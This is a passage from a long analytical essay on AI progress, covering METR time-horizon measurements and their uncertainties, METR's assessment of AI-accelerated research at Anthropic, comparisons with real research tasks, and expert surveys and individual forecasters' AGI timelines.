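In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt moved away from very short timelines after OpenAI released GPT-5. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might give models a time horizon of about eight hours by then. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, up from the previous record of 1 hour 50 minutes. On a stricter measure, the length of task that GPT-5 completed 80% of the time, the result was only 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the *AI 2027* scenario, whose curve reached four hours by the end of 2025.

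GPT-5 was good evidence against unusually fast progress. But it was weak evidence that AGI was harder than the trend implied, because it set a new record and was roughly on that trend.

The measurement was also less certain than it looked. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated GPT-5's time horizon with a larger set of tasks. The estimate rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and the new confidence interval ran from 117 to 480 minutes.

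Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Progress was faster, and according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt said in November 2026 that his forecast had been seriously wrong.

A single strong model can mislead people too. When the best time horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. Then Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, two and a half months after the previous record, and Cotra published a post called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the best public reading in November 2026 was 27 hours, close to her original median, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

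### Five indicators

Most of the latest measurements come from three documents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's newest time horizons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one company from the inside. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measured how well AI agents do the company's own research work.

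| Indicator | If AGI is harder than expected | If current methods are on course | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling trends | Each increase in computing power buys less ability than before | Ability keeps rising at the old rate or faster | Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures in April 2026 |
| Time horizons | Growth stalls when tasks take people weeks or months | Doubling continues through those lengths | Up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months |
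| Transfer to work that is hard to check | Models fall further behind people's judgment as they get better at code | Judgment improves along with code | Models are improving, but METR's staff found none of their proposed tests useful |
| Benchmarks against real work | Scores rise while success on real jobs barely moves | Both rise together | OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March |
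| Speed of AI research | AI saves researchers time but progress does not speed up | Progress speeds up as AI does more of the work | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |

Epoch AI found no acceleration on one measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not aimed much of their reinforcement learning at conditions like these, so recent gains may be narrower than the other measures suggest. But the data included only about a year from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

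More direct evidence would be a very large training run whose error stayed well above the curve fitted to smaller runs, even after engineers had looked for mistakes. This would show that returns to computing power were weakening, but it would provide less evidence of a missing ability. Outsiders rarely see such curves.

Any claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A rise from 40% to 50% on a test may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than a rise from 80% to 90%. A curve of test scores can therefore bend because the questions get harder at that point, even if the models are improving steadily.

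### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizons avoid part of this problem by using hours of human work as the unit. In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of software and AI research tasks and on 66 new, shorter ones. METR then runs each model on the same tasks, about eight times per task according to Epoch AI's page *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve to the results. The curve can take this form:

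P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

P is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which P is 50%.

A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people 27 hours, though it may finish them much sooner. Because it fails the other half, it can't be trusted with a task of that length. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by Marcus, argued in May 2026 that a graph of 50% success gives no information about reliability. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the fitted curve holds at higher success rates, its horizon at 95% was less than four minutes.

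Marcus also notes that the curve for 80% success has the same general shape as the one for 50%. If the ratio between them stays at GPT-5's level, models will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about two and a half doublings after they reach 50%, a delay of nine months at the current pace. Reliability would be a much bigger obstacle if that ratio grew.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the more basic complaint that the tasks are unrealistic. Software can score all of them. None requires working with or against other agents, few require conserving a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. The first complaint matters more for AGI, because management, sales and much of research involve the features that METR's original tasks leave out.

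### The November 2026 reading

In their update of November 20, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. As a rough check on the doubling time, the best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so 27 hours is almost five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months.

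That counts against a forecast in the post *METR Time Horizons*, which found the same pace in early 2026. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. No slowdown had appeared by late November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. As models improve, they solve nearly every task METR has, which leaves too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which they succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Longer tasks would help, but timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. The task set METR released in January has 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, but people had been timed on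 only 5 of them, and the other times were estimates.

Some of the errors bias horizons in opposite directions. In March 2026, METR warned that noise in the human completion times probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One method suggested lowering them by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR also normally uses only times from people who succeeded at a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

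In the same reanalysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the slope, but the author could not test for this.

The choice of period affects the estimated doubling time more. Using its January task set and older estimates for the earliest models, METR found a doubling time of 197 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last two are shorter than the old task set gave for the same periods, which METR attributes to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

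*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. It analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed shape for the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive. It can't explain the fast growth since then, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and beyond that point difficulty rises almost steadily with each doubling.

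### How far away the finishing line is

Even a perfectly measured trend gives no date for AGI until someone says how long a horizon AGI requires. If horizons double every T months, the time needed to go from 27 hours to a longer horizon H is:

months = T × log₂(H / 27)

A working year is about 2,000 hours. The table uses METR's current pace and the older pace of one doubling every seven months, and counts from November 2026.

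| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 22 months (September 2028) | 43 months (June 2030) |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 34 months (September 2029) | 67 months (June 2032) |

Making the requirement ten times longer delays the forecast date by about a year at the faster pace and about two years at the slower one. If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the date shifts by only about four months at the faster pace. Forecasters argue about whether a model's true horizon is 15 hours or 40, but the answer hardly affects the date.

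None of these combinations delays the milestone by decades. A delay that long would require growth to slow greatly or stop, which might happen if long projects demand an ability that short ones don't. Over a ten-year project, goals change, people leave, and a bad decision in the second year may not cause trouble until the sixth. If progress stalled on tasks that take people several weeks, that would be strong evidence of a missing ability, as long as developers still had plenty of computing power and METR had good measurements at those lengths. At the current pace, models should reach tasks that take people 160 hours, about a month of work, around the middle of 2027.

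### Work that is hard to check

The new METR tests include tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

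Even people who think current methods are enough expect models to be weaker at judgment today, because developers have trained them mainly on work that software can check. The useful measurement is therefore how fast judgment improves. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. If judgment improved steadily while models trained mostly on code and mathematics, that would suggest that skill at checkable work carries over to judgment. If judgment stayed flat through several generations of models, it would become much more likely that current methods are not enough.

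The success rates OpenAI reports for its agents don't closely track how easy the work is to check. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks launching them and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. Code is usually easier to check than a memo, yet the agents did better at communication. This may be partly because a mediocre memo is more likely to pass as a success than a program that crashes.

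### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI were already speeding up AI research, a slowdown in computing power would matter less and a missing idea might turn up sooner. METR studied whether this was happening at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, without taking payment. It interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the use of AI agents and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the study took the effort of about two and a half full-time people.

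METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Scores on that index have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

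That interval covers statistical noise but not every choice in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it made other choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this last result may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

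Ord also arrived at about 1.4, using a different method. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos in a much larger run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump. Allowing for that jump leaves a smaller change in the underlying pace. When Mythos first appeared, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised a similar possibility and suggested that later models might fall back toward the old trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration as a whole. According to Rodriguez, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris told Ord that METR's conclusion rests mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic removed from the public version.

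#### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If total progress has doubled and the effects of the causes add up, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help and twice the old rate with it. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

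Some of the support for that guess comes from employees' own estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress sped up far less. The employees may be overestimating the gain, or their extra work may be running into other limits, such as the computing power available for experiments.

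Surveys like this are weak evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticized its small sample, its broad questions and the way it presented them. People also find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Controlled trials can instead understate how much AI helps, if developers leave out tasks where it would save a lot of time. When METR tried to compare coding with and without AI, one developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

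#### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months. It found no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, computing power for experiments, or data would be a serious obstacle. It has limited confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

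Outsiders can't check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

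METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index favors checkable tasks, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates were still rising, and because the index has sometimes understated practical gains. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. That threshold is roughly two years of progress in one year.

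The study is fairly strong evidence that returns are not already fading, since even 1.4 times the old rate is faster than the extrapolation that defines "harder than expected". It is much weaker evidence about whether models lack an ability that AGI needs, because a company can double its speed on well-specified tasks even if its models never become able to run a department or ask an original question. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

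### Naam's comparison with real work

The most direct challenge to METR's graph comes from data on what AI agents do inside the companies that build them. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that these data contradict both METR's trend and the forecasts that rely on it. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style time horizons, then compared them with horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the real-task horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

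Naam also gives much larger ratios of 133 and 177, based on an estimate that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. These ratios imply real-work horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. They are less convincing because they no longer compare the same models and because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction. METR measured a horizon about that long for the best public models in November, but at 50% success, and horizons at 80% are usually several times shorter.

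OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough independent check. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's formula to them, treating tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
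| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's 12 minutes is close to the 80% figures, so he is still right that agents are far less reliable on OpenAI's research tasks than METR's graph suggests. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate used. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long as the horizon on real work, not 133 times. The 50% horizon on real work also doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's current pace but faster than its old seven-month trend.

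The 80% horizon barely grew, which is the best evidence in the data for a harder path. But that horizon is also the least secure number in the table, because it depends on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could complete, such as making a wrong idea work. Naam's critics have raised this objection, which matters most at high success rates. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Leaving out the impossible tasks would raise October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 33.

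Other differences between the two kinds of task are harder to adjust for. OpenAI's researchers choose what to give their agents, and the company estimates how long each task would have taken a person. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, while a real assignment may depend on things that only the researcher's colleagues know. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. Anthropic's figures look better, with Tom's Hardware reporting that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But nobody can place those tasks on the same scale without knowing how long they would take a person.

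The projected dates depend heavily on which success rate is used as the standard. If the 50% horizon on real work kept doubling every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030, about two years later than METR's trend implies. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as it appears to have grown between March and October, it would take about 20 years to reach 2,000 hours, or about seven if 15% of the tasks in both months were impossible. These figures are extrapolated from two readings seven months apart, so none of them is a forecast. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by publishing how often its agents fail at tasks that a person then completes.

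## What forecasts and expert surveys can show

Benchmarks and success rates on real work are consistent with very different AGI dates, so many people rely on expert opinion instead. Experts' AI forecasts have been both too early and too late, and two arguments that AGI may be harder than expected depend on how well experts forecast. The first is that if most AI researchers doubt that current methods will reach AGI, that seems like a reason to doubt it too. The second is that if experts have been predicting human-level AI too early since the 1950s, today's short timelines may be the same mistake.

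### Forecasts that came too soon

The founders of AI expected quick results. In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, John McCarthy and colleagues thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes predictions from the following years. In 1960, Herbert Simon said machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1961, Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot in 10 or 15 years.

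Progress then stalled. In 1973 the Lighthill report to the British government was extremely negative about the field's prospects, and funding fell sharply. A second boom in the 1980s, based on expert systems (programs that apply rules written by human specialists), also ended in disappointment. At the workshop's 50th anniversary, McCarthy said, "AI was harder than we thought."

Driverless cars are a newer example. In 2016 Business Insider forecast 10 million of them by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. Both were wrong about the timing, but Waymo's cars show that the technology is possible.

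These failures are weak evidence that AGI is distant. Simon's forecast would have failed whether AGI arrives in 2028 or in 2080, so its failure is almost no evidence for one date over the other. It does show that brilliant people can be confident and badly wrong. Some early forecasts also look better now than they once did. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, which was right by the loosest current definitions of AGI.

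### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 predictions it classed as expert, 21 put the arrival 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked similar. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

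Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts' forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but that comparison was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but Sarma and colleagues were still quoting the original conclusion in 2026.

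When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, AI researchers had placed 27% of theirs 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for people working specifically on AGI and 47% for futurists. The people who had chosen to work on AGI were among the most optimistic. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives this kind of self-selection as one of two likely causes of overly early forecasts. The other is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

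The paper's more general argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People forecast well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting AGI has either advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also separate "grind," meaning progress from steady work and money, from insight, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis would take. People can predict grind fairly well but can hardly predict insight at all. If AGI needs a missing idea, forecasts of its date should have much wider error bars, and the idea could come surprisingly early as well as late.

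### Mitchell's diagnosis

Mitchell attributes the repeated overconfidence to four fallacies:

1. People treat success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon.
2. They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, though machines have often found chess easier than walking down a crowded sidewalk.
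3. They describe programs with words like "understand," and name tests after the abilities they hope to measure. A program can then beat people at "reading comprehension" by exploiting patterns in the questions.
4. They assume that intelligence is all in the brain and doesn't depend on having a body.

The second point has held up best, because AI has now proved famous conjectures but still fails more than half of the robotics benchmark Ember-0. The first point is harder to apply now that a single model can succeed at more than one narrow task. The same model can write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games.

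Mitchell's own examples also show how quickly such a diagnosis can become outdated. In 2021 Mitchell named three technologies that had proved much harder than expected: self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions. ChatGPT appeared the following year. The fallacies explain why an optimist might be wrong, but they give no estimate of how long the remaining difficulties will last.

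### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2023, experts have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers in the fall of 2023 when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but it took about three.

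A forecast about programming failed even faster. Experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median forecast of 33% for the best score on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Someone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have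 done well.

The evidence for a skeptical forecast can become outdated even if the forecast may still be correct. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027, partly because language models "can't reason." At the time, the best score on the original ARC puzzles was 43%, compared with an average of 84% for people. Models have since scored above 95% on the harder second version. Kannegieter could still be right about 2027, but would need a different argument.

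Most of these misses involve mathematics and code, where automatic checks make training easier. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also thought AI was 17 years from being able to install the wiring in a new house, and that estimate still looks reasonable. Their errors are a good reason to expect fast progress on work that can be checked automatically, but a weaker reason to think they are wrong about everything else AGI requires.

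### The AAAI survey

The best-known survey result suggesting that current approaches are insufficient for AGI comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which surveyed 475 AI researchers and published the results in March 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI.

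The respondents were giving an opinion about methods, not dates, and it doesn't specify what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models had been available for only about six months at the time of the survey, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger pretraining runs. They could have been right about those runs but wrong about today's methods. The survey also predates AI's recent proofs and high scores on ARC-AGI-2.

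Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much such a result should count. Suppose the probability that most experts express doubt is 90% if current methods are insufficient, and 60% even if they are sufficient, because experts have often underestimated these methods. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise the probability that current methods are insufficient from 40% to 50%. The result is therefore evidence of insufficiency, but much weaker evidence than the 76% figure might suggest.

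A newer survey suggests that opinion is now more divided. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 52% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods are enough and 26% said they might be. The sample was small and the question was different, so the drop from 76% to 52% doesn't measure a change in opinion.

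Two-thirds of the same researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52% thought it needed a breakthrough, at least 18% must have believed both. These researchers did not take the need for a breakthrough to mean a long wait.

### The Grace surveys

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is the usual source for claims about when AI researchers expect AGI. Its 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had all recently published at one of six leading venues. Each person answering a timing question gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

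In this survey, 1,714 respondents estimated when there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." That is much stricter than the usual meaning of AGI. On average, their forecasts put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Another 774 people estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their average forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

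A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the difference between the two milestones does not easily explain a 69-year gap between the forecasts. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only people asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and may have been thinking about when employers would adopt AI, even though they were told not to.

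Smaller changes in wording mattered too. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away when people named the year in which it would reach a given probability, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for particular years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers, and finds that people have reported the earlier date far more widely.

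The researchers repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that, among 1,580 respondents, the 50% date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the experts were not simply placing AI a fixed distance into the future. Even the latest answers predate the progress of 2025 and 2026. The sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to find respondents.

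More recent forecasts don't always give earlier dates. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecast in April and May 2026 was 2050. The panel was forecasting AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. That milestone is easier than HLMI in most respects, yet its date is eight years later. The two surveys asked different people, so this doesn't show that experts became more pessimistic. Lee contrasts the panel's forecast with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which in October predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it.

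### How individual forecasters have moved

Individual forecasters have changed their dates more often than the surveys, but they rarely use the same milestone.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher: 50% chance before 2029 (August 2026) | Same milestone: likely in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Toby Ord | | Transformative AI: median 2038 (2026) |
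| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person: median 2032 | AI that matches the best experts in every field: by 2030 (November 2026) |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work: median 2045 | Full automation: median 2040 (November 2026) |

#### The *AI 2027* group

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In January 2026, The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario (*AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*). Kokotajlo's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario was published, and were now "around 2030."

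Many press reports made this change look much bigger than it was. The group's December 2025 model gave May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色's headline, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, used the Automated Coder date for the arrival of AGI. Voss reported the superintelligence date as Kokotajlo's own median for AGI, which had supposedly moved from 2027 to 2034.

The group then moved its dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. One reason for the change was measured progress, which led Kokotajlo to estimate that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude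 Opus 4.6, and judged that an Automated Coder would need to complete one-year tasks 80% of the time, rather than three-year tasks. On a simple extrapolation, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

By August the group was less willing to rely on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers. Their forecast dates became slightly earlier.

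Forecasts shifted most in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a leading company's human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the shift but puts the chance below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz also thinks many of the November revisions should have come months earlier.

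#### Patel, Erdil and Ord

Patel's earlier forecast, which Forethought quotes, focused on AI's ability to learn on the job. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave its progress in mathematics as a major reason. That progress is much weaker evidence about whether AI can learn on the job.

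Erdil gave the 2040 median in a debate that Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If full automation includes physical work, the new milestone is harder than the old one, so Erdil's views have moved by more than the five years in the table.

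Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. Ord's 80% interval for its arrival runs from three to 100 years from the time of the forecast. Ord gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, but the forecast is broad enough to be compatible with most of the others in the table.

### What the revisions show

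Some of the revisions seem to reflect what forecasters learned. Kokotajlo's group moved its dates both earlier and later and published its reasons. Forethought also compares Kokotajlo's and Erdil's 2023 forecasts of when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. By early 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier, as one would expect if both were responding to the same evidence.

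Surveys and public forecasts have shifted more often toward earlier dates for AGI than toward later ones. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for a fairly undemanding version of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A good forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed date shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to raise it next year should raise it now. The repeated moves toward earlier dates therefore suggest that forecasters reacted too slowly to new evidence, though a run of real surprises could produce the same pattern.

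Agreement among forecasters is also worth less than it seems. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n equally reliable forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question provide about as much as ten. Several of the November revisions relied on the same METR study, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

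Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Incentives might also explain part of this split, because company staff can profit from optimism. But company staff also see unreleased models, and Todd's comparison gives another reason not to dismiss them, since company leaders' recent forecasts were more accurate than most.

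A better record on short-term forecasts may not settle who is right about AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the median participant in its previous survey was about right on 2025's benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

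## Alternative architectures and what each would replace

Researchers who think AGI needs a missing idea have proposed several candidates, and investors have put billions of dollars into some of them. The proposals differ greatly in how much of current methods they would discard. An alternative architecture here means a design that changes what a system learns from or how it represents and updates knowledge, which excludes a faster transformer trained on the same text.

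### Degrees of departure

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error. Most of the proposed alternatives still use gradient descent.

| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A component inside the transformer | Titans, a Google design whose memory keeps learning during use | Human text, gradient descent and most of the network |
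| The training signal | Agents that learn mainly from their own experience | Neural networks and, so far, gradient descent |
| The way of representing the world | LeCun's design, which predicts abstract states | Transformers, gradient descent and recorded data |
| Deep learning itself | Program synthesis, which searches for a program that fits the examples | Very little in its pure form |

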